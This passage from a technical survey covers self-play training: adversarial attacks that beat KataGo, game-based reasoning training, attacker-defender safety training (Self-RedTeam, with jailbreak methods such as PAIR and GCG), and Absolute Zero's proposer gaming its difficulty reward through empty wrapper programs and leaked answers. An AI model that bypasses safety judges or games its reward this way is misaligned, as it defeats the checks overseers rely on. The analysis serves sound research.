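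The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while a few stray stones still cancelled much of KataGo's territory under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

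Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and got a different strategy. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then captures the ring by filling every empty point next to it. It won every game against KataGo without search and 97.3% at 4,096 visits per move, where they estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

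Yet this adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo. During these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. It had not learned to recognise when a ring-shaped group was in danger. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and, without computer help, beat a top KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The same researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

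KataGo's failure resembles that of the star-and-moon network of Geirhos and colleagues. KataGo's way of judging groups worked in the positions that self-play produced but failed in others. If both copies misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to attack one, so training never corrects the mistake.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program that used a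 vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences.

| Defence | New attack | Visits used by defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
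| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then finds that a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing.

The defences did help. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the nine-round defender used 4,096 visits, and that defender also beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. But with each defence KataGo learned to handle particular rings, and small changes to those rings that made little difference to a human defeated it again. The adversary that won 81% used less than 5% of the defender's training computation.

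The transformer result rules out the type of network used in earlier Go programs as the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives little incentive to explore unusual positions. This is an argument by elimination, and they leave open the possibility that deep learning in general is the cause. They suggest training against a population of varied opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computation, since the attacker's side of the nine-round contest took 18 times as much as the defender's.

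### Language models that play games

When a language model is trained on games, the goal is usually better reasoning on other tasks, so winning is not enough. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses three cards) and a simple trading game. One model plays both sides, writes out its reasoning before each move, and gets a reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game.

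The two sides of a game rarely have equal chances of winning, so the method keeps a separate running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the result. For example, if the first player averages 0.4, a win gives that player an advantage of 0.6 and a loss gives −1.4. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its maths accuracy fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, but the reward, which depends only on who wins, also did nothing to prevent it.

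With the averages in place, Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, raised its average score on eight maths and general reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised the score to only 39.7%. Self-play also did better than training against a fixed opponent. Against a fixed Gemini model, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5% while its gains on the reasoning tests levelled off. In self-play, the win rate stayed between 50% and 53%.

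Some results suggest that a rising standard of play was not the main cause of the gains. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the average to 43.4%, and a game with three cards leaves little room for opponents to keep getting stronger. The gains were also much smaller for models that had already had more training, at 2.0 points for an instruction-tuned Llama model and 1.4 for a model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning output. Self-play may partly have taught the base models to use abilities they already had. Habits such as working through cases became more common in both the games and the maths answers, but that doesn't prove that one increase caused the other.

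Two 2026 papers reran the method and found weaker results. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the official code on the same four-billion-parameter model. The model scored 45% on AMC-23, a maths competition test, down from 50% before training, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. But AMC-23 has only 40 problems, and the rerun's score on another maths test, Minerva, closely matched the original. The rerun may also have had much less training, since Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours for a training run, compared with roughly 200 in the original.

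*Stratagem* attributes the limited transfer to the fact that a win gives equal credit to reasoning that would work elsewhere and to tricks specific to the game. For example, a poker player might fold after calculating the expected value of each option, or because a bet usually means a strong hand. *Stratagem* uses GPT-4 to score how general the reasoning is, and scales the game's training signal by that score. A second score rewards reasoning that develops over the game. This method raised the AMC-23 score to 60%, but it makes the reward depend on another model's judgment.

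*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first trained four models to imitate a larger model's play on the three SPIRAL games, then trained them with SPIRAL's self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
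| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points, which shows that it adds little to a model that has learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. This is not a direct replication, because imitation had already produced some of the possible gain.

Li and colleagues increased the variety of games by having a language model write 26 more inside templates with fixed scoring code. They checked each game against a second model's independent version. With the same amount of imitation data, raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 lifted the smallest model's average score from 59.1 to 63.5. Self-play on the larger set, with a new way of estimating expected reward, then added 0.3 to 2.8 points across the four models.

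### Attackers and defenders in safety training

In safety training, the contest can be close to the target skill. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt to get past the defender's safeguards, the defender answers, and a separate classifier judges the exchange.

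The researchers prove that at equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, provided that a refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score must be at least zero. If some prompt still drew an answer with a negative score, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium. However, "safe" here means safe according to the judge, and real training may never reach equilibrium. Idealised self-play in Go also converges to unbeatable play, but KataGo fell well short of it.

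The proof also points to the defender's easiest shortcut, refusing everything. Half the seed prompts are therefore harmless, and the attacker wins if the defender refuses a harmless request. The attacker could also take a shortcut by changing what a prompt asks for instead of disguising the request, so it earns extra reward when the rewritten prompt keeps the seed's harmful or harmless intent.

A changing defender helped keep the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and it wrote about disinformation campaigns even when the seeds were about other things. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. An attack that works repeatedly gives the defender practice against it, so the attacker has to find another. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all.

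On a set of disguised harmful prompts, self-play cut the attack success rate against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74% to 37%. Training only the defender on fixed prompts cut it to about 50%. The model still answered 97% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, down from 99%. The gains also appeared under judges not used in training, which is evidence that they did not come simply from exploiting the classifier. However, X-Teaming, an automated attacker that adapts over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

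An outside test also found that Self-RedTeam gave limited protection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applied three adaptive attacks to a Qwen model. Self-RedTeam lowered the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, from 45.0% to 37.2%, while the paper's own method, AdvGame, lowered it to 7.2%. GCG, which searches for effective strings of text, had similar success rates against both methods, 23.4% for Self-RedTeam and 25.3% for AdvGame.

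According to later work, competition alone does not guarantee variety. *DACE* (2026) reports that attackers in this kind of game still settle on a few high-reward strategies, and defenders forget how to resist older attacks. It adds a reward for varied strategies and has the defender practise on a pool of past attacks, much as earlier game-playing systems kept old opponents. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several possible causes of narrowing, including the defender's adaptation. To separate them, it includes a comparison in which the defender is frozen. If attacks narrow even then, something else must be the cause, such as updates that keep reinforcing whatever succeeded first.

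The judge can also become the weak point. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) argues that a fixed judge is unreliable over long training, so it trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender. This lets the judge adapt to new attacks but gives up the fixed scoring that protects ordinary games from manipulation.

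## Absolute Zero: programs built from earlier programs

In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues built the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), a model that writes its own exercises. As the proposer, the model may write almost any program, but the Python interpreter determines what the program returns, much as the fixed rules of a game determine who wins. Zhao and colleagues also tried to make the tasks harder by having new programs call old ones, but the model often wrote programs that added nothing to the ones they called.

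### How the loop works

Every AZR task comes from a *triplet*: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. Take this program, which halves even numbers, triples odd ones and adds 1, and does so twelve times:

```python
def g(n):
    for _ in range(12):
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
    return n
```

For the input 27 it returns 322. Hiding different parts of the triplet gives three types of task:

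- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input 27, and has to predict 322. It can't run the code, so it has to trace the steps in writing.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output 322, and has to find an input that produces it. The verifier runs the program on the solver's answer, so any input that gives 322 is correct.
- **Induction.** The solver sees several input-output pairs and a short message from the proposer, and has to write the program. The verifier also tests the program on pairs that the solver hasn't seen. This discourages programs that merely list the known answers, much like the lists of train labels that Helff and colleagues found.

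Abduction can be easier than it looks. The input 1,318,912 is also correct here, because halving it twelve times gives 322. A solver could therefore answer every abduction task about this program by multiplying the output by 4,096.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input, and the interpreter supplies the output. For induction, the proposer gets a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and a message. For all three, the answer key comes from running code, so the model can't introduce errors into it.

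The system accepts a proposed program if it runs without an error, returns a value, uses no forbidden modules, and gives the same output on two runs. The last check excludes most programs that depend on chance. These checks establish that a task has a definite answer, but they don't measure whether the model would learn from it.

Valid triplets go into a buffer for their task type. Zhao and colleagues supplied a single starting program, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model wrote the rest of the starting set. After that, the proposer's prompt for each new deduction or abduction task contains six earlier triplets and an instruction to write something different. A valid triplet stays in the buffer even if it earned no difficulty reward. Degenerate tasks can therefore be reused as examples for the proposer, or as practice for the solver when a batch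 has too few new tasks.

The solver attempts each proposed task eight times, and the proposer earns a difficulty reward of 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if all the attempts succeed or all fail. A proposal that fails validation counts as badly formatted and scores −1.

Unlike GRPO, the system updates the solver using one answer per task. It compares that answer's reward with the average for all tasks of the same type, keeping a separate average for each of the six combinations of role and task type. A correct answer to a task that the solver always gets right can therefore still have a positive advantage, whereas under GRPO its advantage would be zero. The zero reward discourages the proposer from writing such tasks, but any that it does write still affect training.

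### The 2025 results

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model, without any human-written problems. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six maths tests. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained by reinforcement learning, which used 57,000 curated problems. Models that other groups trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

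Larger coding models gained more, with gains of 5.7 points at three billion parameters, 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at fourteen billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points from Absolute Zero and 4.5 from ordinary RLVR on human-written maths problems.

Much of the rise in the maths average from 23.9% may be ability that ordinary post-training would also have brought out, since the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model averages 37.0% on the same tests. Some of the tests are also tiny. The AIME 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so the rise from 6.7% to 20.0% means four more correct answers.

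Training the proposer accounted for a small part of the gain. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model, the full system raised the combined average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When the researchers trained only the solver and just prompted the proposer, the score reached 45.4%, about four-fifths of the improvement. Removing the earlier triplets from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8%, and training on deduction alone lowered it to 43.3%. The variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than rewarding the proposer for difficulty. In a later rerun, *CompassPlay* found that the difficulty reward helped in coding but not in maths.

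### Functions that call earlier functions

The composition experiment appears in an appendix of approaches that didn't help. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that because programs can call other programs, the model could build on its own earlier work. Programs from the start of training tend to be simple and later ones harder, so the team expected new programs to inherit this growing difficulty if they had to use old ones.

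For each deduction or abduction proposal, the system chose between an ordinary program and a composite one with equal probability. For a composite, it drew a number from one to three and picked that many earlier programs at random. It then prompted the model to write a program that used all of them, and discarded any result that didn't.

The earlier programs could not be composites. This limited the curriculum from the start, because new composites could not build on previous ones. A later composite could be harder only if its components were harder or the model did more with them.

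Zhao and colleagues saw no significant difference from the simpler system. One failure they describe is that the model often wrote an outer program f that just returned the output of g, the program it had been told to use, so f(g(x)) = g(x). They don't report how often this happened, so it is unclear whether it was the main reason the experiment failed.

A worked example shows how the shortcut earns reward. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. Suppose the solver predicts the output of g correctly 40% of the time, and the proposer writes this composite:

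```python
def f(n):
    return g(n)
```

The program runs, gives the same output every time and calls g, so it passes every check. The solver's work is to trace g, just as before, so the solve rate is still 0.4 and the proposer's reward is 0.6. The proposer earns as much as it would for writing a new program of the same difficulty, while the solver gets another copy of an old exercise. (With eight attempts the average reward is slightly lower, at 0.58, because all eight fail 1.7% of the time.)

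The difficulty reward alone doesn't explain why a proposer would choose the wrapper, because an honest composite can get a higher reward. Suppose the composite adds a step that the solver gets right 60% of the time once it has traced g correctly. The solve rate falls to 0.24 and the reward rises to 0.76. After allowing for cases in which all eight attempts fail, the average reward is 0.65, compared with 0.58 for the wrapper.

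But new code can crash or fail another check, which scores −1. The wrapper carries almost no such risk, because g has already passed. With these numbers, the wrapper earns more on average once about 4% of composites with new code are invalid. Avoiding penalties can take up much of a proposer's training. Wingard, who reproduced a narrowed version of AZR on number puzzles with two teammates, reports that the proposer's reward stayed low until about step 180 of a 200-step run. It then rose from negative to zero as the three-billion-parameter model learned to format its proposals. Still, the wrapper may just be an easy way to satisfy the prompt, which the model would have used without any reward.

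The shortcut is also limited, because a wrapper earns reward only while the solver still finds g hard. The system picked components at random from the whole buffer, which would come to include many programs the solver had mastered, and a wrapper around one of those earns nothing. This fits the reported outcome that composition brought no clear benefit but didn't ruin training.

### Would requiring a different output help?

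Zhao and colleagues suggest a stricter reward that uses the interpreter to enforce f(g(x)) ≠ g(x) and penalises programs that fail. They left this to future work, so the following analysis of the proposal is not an experimental result. The table applies the check to five versions of f with the input 27, for which g returns 322.

| What f returns | f(27) | Passes the check? | What f adds to g |
|---|---|---|---|
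| g(n) | 322 | No | Nothing |
| g(n) + 1 | 323 | Yes | One addition |
| The last digit of n, after calling g(n) and ignoring the result | 7 | Yes | Nothing, and the solver can skip g |
| 0 if n is 27, otherwise g(n) | 0 | Yes | One special case |
| g(g(n)) if g(n) is odd, otherwise g(n) | 322 | No | A second trace of g for some inputs |

The proposer can easily get around the check by adding 1. If the solver gets the addition right 98% of the time, the solve rate falls from 0.4 for the plain wrapper to 0.392, and the proposer's reward rises from 0.6 to 0.608. The solver would learn nothing more about combining programs.

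A program that calls g and ignores the result also passes. If it then returned only the last digit of n, the proposer would earn no reward, because the solver would always get it right. But the proposer could replace that last step with any new program. If the solver gets the new program right 40% of the time, the proposer earns 0.6 for a task that looks like a composite, although g has no effect on the answer.

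The last two programs in the table show why a check on one input is not enough. The program with a special case for 27 passes because f and g differ on that input, which the system happens to test, even though they agree on every other number. The check would discard the final program, which does combine two computations. That program fails the check at 27, but at 54 g returns 107, which is odd, so the solver has to trace g a second time to reach 206.

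A difference on one input proves that the two programs aren't identical, but testing one input can't show whether they agree on the others. For a single deduction task this may not matter much, because the solver sees only that input. But the buffer keeps the program, and the proposer may later write new inputs for it in an induction task. Testing more inputs would catch the special case for 27, but no finite set of tests covers infinitely many inputs. Computer scientists have also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output.

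A stronger test compares the composite with many simpler programs on many inputs. Ma and Anand (2026) did this in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, using a small programming language with 119 operations on coloured grids. They call a program *reducible* if a shallower one, with fewer layers of operations, computes the same thing. Their pipeline rules out 85 pairs of operations known to be equivalent to something simpler. It also compares each program with its own parts on eight random grids, and with all the one-step programs and a large sample of deeper ones on 29 chosen grids.

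Even with this in place, when Ma and Anand audited 500 two-step training programs on 1,029 grids, they found two that were equivalent to one-step programs. In both, the outer operation left the inner one's output unchanged, the same shortcut that appeared in AZR.

In their experiments, false composites made training less effective. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 450 one-step programs and 100 two-step ones. They then gave it new two-step tasks, each with three input-output examples, and counted a task as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. The model solved 18.3% of the tasks when the two-step training programs were irreducible and their examples were chosen to rule out one-step explanations. It solved 6.9% with irreducible programs but ordinary examples, and at most 0.6% with reducible programs. When about a quarter of the two-step programs were replaced by reducible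 ones, it solved an average of 11.4% over six runs.

These models imitated programs from a fixed generator, so the experiment doesn't test self-play directly. But it suggests that a solver would learn almost nothing about composition from a buffer full of wrappers.

In AZR, this kind of comparison would catch many programs that ignore g's result, since a simpler program without the call gives the same output. It would probably not catch g(n) + 1, because that program may not have a simpler equivalent. Python also has no short list of one-step programs to compare with, so the search would be far less complete than in the grid language.

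Another possible fix is to reward the proposer for the drop in solve rate between g and f. In the example, adding 1 would earn 0.008 and the honest composite would earn 0.16. But with eight attempts at each program, the standard error of the difference is about 0.23, which is larger than either drop. A proposer could also lower the solve rate with a tedious multiplication, without combining programs in any interesting way.

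Other designs form composites differently. Some use a fixed procedure outside the model to combine the parts. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) keeps a trained proposer but has it carry out its own task in an interactive environment, as Alice did in the simulated worlds. The proposer can reach one outcome and build a later part of the task on it, and the system uses the states the proposer reached to check the solver's work. Comparing successive states would show whether a later part had changed anything.

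### Complexity and variety rewards

Zhao and colleagues also tried to reward difficulty with bonuses based on the program's text. They used two standard software engineering measures: Halstead complexity, which depends on a program's operators and operands, and a maintainability score. To encourage variety, they tried one bonus for programs that differed from the examples in the prompt and another for inputs or outputs that had rarely appeared before. The variety bonuses made no significant difference to performance, and the complexity bonuses were not useful enough to keep.

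The programs became more complex and varied during ordinary training, even without a reward for either. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer had learned to write harder tasks. But these measures describe only how the code looks, and a task with a complicated program can be easier to solve than it appears.

One of the abduction tasks in the paper illustrates this. The proposer presents the problem as reconstructing a matrix from a jumbled list, and writes a long function with a zigzag pattern and comments about factorials and prime numbers. The function uses only the list's length, never its values, so any list of 20 items gives the printed output. The supposed final transformation returns its input unchanged. The solver still has to do some arithmetic to work out the number 20, but it doesn't have to reconstruct anything.

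The researchers added the bonuses to the difficulty reward, which gave the most stable training but could make this problem worse. A complicated program earns its bonus even when the solver always or never gets it right. If the bonus multiplied the difficulty reward instead, such a program would earn nothing.

### Hints and leaked answers

Removing comments from the programs also backfired. Many proposed programs contained comments that explained what the code did. Zhao and colleagues expected tasks to become harder without them, but performance fell significantly. They suggest that the comments act as messages from the proposer to the solver, and that some tasks are impossible without them.

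That may well be right, but hints also give the proposer another way to control its reward. The proposer earns nothing for an impossible task. It could add a comment that gives away just enough of the answer for the solver to succeed occasionally, which would earn a reward without making the underlying problem any more suitable for practice.

The researchers also found a more direct leak, in which some programs revealed the answer through variables declared outside the main function, especially in abduction tasks. Removing these variables noticeably lowered performance on the self-made tasks. Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations. The proposer does not know that the system will alter its tasks before setting the reward, so the reward may no longer match what it wrote. The solver may also learn from reasoning towards an answer it can already see. The researchers left the variables in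 for the final experiments.

A less favourable explanation is that the solver had been getting some tasks right by reading the leaked answers. Its score on self-made tasks would then fall once the leaks were gone, even if its ability hadn't changed. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to compare results on outside tests with and without the variables, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

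Two other changes to the tasks helped little. Asking the solver to predict which error a faulty program would raise made no noticeable difference. Starting the buffer with human-written problems from the programming site LeetCode raised coding scores early on, but they levelled off at about the same point as in the standard system, and maths scores were lower.

### Did the tasks really get harder?

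Measuring difficulty independently of the code's appearance requires giving the same solver tasks from different stages of training. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) did this with 800 deduction tasks from an AZR run. The original seven-billion-parameter coding model and its AZR-trained version each attempted every task eight times. Later tasks had lower solve rates and drew longer answers, so the proposer had learned to write harder tasks. The test doesn't show whether the added difficulty came from deeper reasoning or from longer calculations.

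Chae and colleagues also changed the proposer's reward to 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and is again zero at both extremes. The GRPO multiplier and the p(1 − p) score both favour a 50% solve rate, but the change lowered final validation accuracy by 2%. One possible reason is that AZR doesn't compare several answers to the same task when it updates the solver, so the argument for that target is weaker than under GRPO.

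The alternative reward would also make the wrapper shortcut more attractive. In the earlier example, the wrapper with a solve rate of 0.4 would earn 0.8, and the genuine composite with a solve rate of 0.24 would earn 0.48. Chae and colleagues didn't use composite programs, so the wrapper's advantage can't explain their result, but it is a reason not to combine a 50% target with forced composition.

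They also tested whether harder tasks had led to new abilities. They used *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, on two coding tests and the AIME maths competition. The trained models did better than the original models when k was small but worse when k was large. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find with enough attempts. However, the disadvantage at large k was not statistically significant, and the researchers think self-play preserved the original models' range better than standard RLVR does. They tested only models with three and seven billion parameters.

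Chae and colleagues argue that this limit is built into the method. AZR trains only on answers that the model produces, so it cannot reinforce a correct answer that the model would never give. In practice, a language model gives almost every answer at least a tiny probability. For such models, they argue only the weaker claim that each update can raise the total probability of very unlikely answers by no more than a limited factor.

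The weaker version still allows large increases in that probability. If each update could raise it by 5%, 500 updates could raise it by a factor of more than ten billion. The argument also treats each task separately, although training a neural network on one task can change its answers to others. The pass@k results therefore provide better evidence than the theory does that these particular AZR runs added few new abilities.

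## Chaining problems whose answers are known

In Zhao and colleagues' composition experiment, the learner wrote its own composites and often just wrapped an old program in a function that added nothing. A fixed procedure can also build composites, by feeding the output of one task into the next. Because the procedure earns no reward, nothing pushes it towards empty wrappers. Experiments that use it can show whether composite tasks teach a solver anything when the proposer can't take this shortcut.

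### Nested string functions

For *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short Python functions that change a string, for example by sorting its letters or deleting its vowels. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as func_16, so that a model couldn't guess from its name what the function did.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model saw each function's code and worked out its output on sample strings. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so it had to memorise what each function did. The second stage used reinforcement learning on prompts that showed only the functions' names, with a reward for the right final string.

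A task's depth is the number of functions it nests. If one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, the depth-2 task turns "tihess" into "sehit". Separate copies of the model were trained on depth-1 tasks, on depth-2 tasks and on an equal mix of both. The composite tasks in training used one group of functions, and the tests used the rest, with 256 problems at each depth.

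Training one model on single functions raised its accuracy at depth 1 to about 90%, but left it below 25% at depth 2 and near zero beyond that. A second model, trained on depth 2, reached 64% at depth 2, 27% at depth 3 and about 15% at depth 4, although it had never practised chains of three or four functions. On depth-3 problems, more than half of the first model's responses ignored the nesting altogether. The second model never did this, and its most common mistake was getting an individual function wrong.

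The training method also mattered. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned another copy on its own correct answers to the same depth-2 tasks, instead of using reinforcement learning. It reached only 15% at depth 2 and never passed 2.6% at depth 3. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast in a symbol-rewriting task, where this kind of fine-tuning helped early and then stalled.

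These results are more encouraging than the pass@k tests of Absolute Zero, in which the trained models lost their lead over the starting models when both had many attempts. At depth 5, Yuan and colleagues' model trained on the mix led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. At depths 1 and 2, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in the earlier work. Yuan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning often seems to add no new abilities because researchers test it on problems the starting model can already solve.

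The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (e.g. 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). Models learned the basics of Countdown in the first stage, then did reinforcement learning on strings alone. Their accuracy on three-number puzzles was 17% without the string training, 20% after training on single functions and 35% after training that included composites. A model that had practised string composites but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied models trained on Countdown itself in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* These models could handle more numbers and new expression shapes, but stayed weak on expressions that nest most of the operations on the right-hand side, so depth alone doesn't determine how hard a composite is.

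A fixed procedure can still build an empty composite by accident, as Ma and Anand found with their grid programs. One of the 25 functions deletes the last letter of a string if its length is odd, and another doubles every letter. If the doubling comes first, the length is always even, so the deletion function does nothing. But random pairing will rarely produce such a case.

### Results that disagree

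Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, found that training a model on separate skills did little to help it combine them. They generated maths problems from templates and trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of skills, leaving out any problem that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems typically rose by about 6 percentage points or less. It did not rise at all for the pair that joined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots.

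Yuan and colleagues point out that this training included no composites, and neither did their own depth-1 training, which also failed. The lack of composites is probably part of the explanation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the same asymmetry, where training on composites also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough for composites.

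But the two experiments also use "composition" to mean different things. In one OMEGA example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a cubic. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. A solver can find the answer, x² + 1, by factoring both polynomials and taking the factor they share, but not by solving one practice problem and passing the result to the other. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a solver could do one skill at a time, which is how a solver works through nested string functions. Success on nested functions therefore doesn't show that training on composites would fix the OMEGA failures.

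The sharper disagreement is with *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), which used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 that wraps around at 11. Each number was represented by a shuffled symbol. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations to apply. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. A composite chains several such problems, feeding each answer into the next.

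One version of the model first saw worked examples that included two-part chains, and another saw only single problems. Both then did reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The first version improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all, even though it had learned to solve the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but doesn't teach it from scratch, and they note that this conflicts with the string-function results.

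The results may conflict because the learners started from different points. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on chains of two, which it sometimes solved from the start. The arithmetic model without composition examples started on chains of three to five. If all eight of its attempts at a chain failed, GRPO gave it no gradient. Training that model on two-part chains first would test this explanation, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't report such a run. The larger Llama model's pretraining data also presumably included nested function calls, so it may not have been learning composition from scratch.

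### Joining two maths problems with a variable

Both experiments use artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary maths problems that had become too easy. When a four-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on about 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, the share it solved in all eight attempts rose from almost zero to over 50% within 50 training steps, then levelled off at around 75%, leaving only about 3,000 problems that could still provide a gradient.

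Their procedure joins two problems as follows:

1. The first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. The procedure adds a definition: let X be this sum.
2. The second problem asks the solver to simplify 2((5p + 1) − 2p·4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9) to the form ap − b. The procedure replaces the 1 in 5p + 1 with Y.
3. Since 7 − 1 = 6, the procedure adds a linking sentence: Y is 6 less than X.

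The solver now has to find X, subtract 6 and use the result in the second problem. The second problem's answer is still 16p − 31, so nobody has to work out a new one. A separate language model does the rewriting and checks each step, but it doesn't train on the results. Xu and colleagues kept roughly 199,000 of about 240,000 possible pairs.

Joining two problems makes success less certain even when both are easy. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) emphasises that a single attempt has to solve both. If a solver gets each problem right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right in 81% of attempts. The chance that eight attempts all succeed falls from 43% for one problem to 19% for the pair.

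Xu and colleagues built about 400 composites from 200 test problems. OpenMath-Reasoning-1.5B always solved 81.5% of ordinary problems but only 41.4% of composites. For JustRL-1.5B, a further-trained version of the same model, the share fell from 88.5% to 60.0%.

Chaining may turn some problems that the model always solved into ones it can't solve at all. When both source problems were hard, the share that the model never solved rose from 6.0% to 26.9%. But the share with mixed results, which provides a gradient, also rose, from 29.9% to 52.2%. The best results came from a hard problem followed by an easy one, which raised the share with mixed results from 1.7% to 58.6%.

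The link between the two parts also causes errors. Xu and colleagues inspected 40 composites that a model failed even though it could solve both parts separately. In 22 of them, the model went wrong at the link, for example by carrying forward the wrong value. After training on composites, only 7 of these errors remained.

The table shows average scores on six maths, science and general knowledge tests after training on the original problems or on composites.

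| Model | Original 12,000 problems | 12,000 composites | 199,000 composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 33.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.2 | 40.7 | 39.7 |

Composites helped models of every size, and most of the gain remained when the number of prompts was equal. Xu and colleagues also conclude that larger models benefit more, but the evidence for that is weaker than the last row suggests. After ordinary training, the 30-billion-parameter model scored well below the 14-billion one and barely above the smallest. It uses only part of its network for each token, and the standard training recipe may have suited it badly. Among the other three models, the gain from the full set of composites grew only from 3.3 to 4.3 points.

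Another comparison used only the 7,200 problems that a partly trained model already solved every time. Sampling up to 32 attempts per problem to find rare failures raised the model's average score from 22.2% to 22.6%. Using composites of the same problems, with eight attempts each, raised it to 24.9%. Training on prompts that contained two unconnected problems did worse than training on the originals (24.8% compared with 28.1%), so longer prompts alone don't explain the benefit.

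### Lengthening the chain

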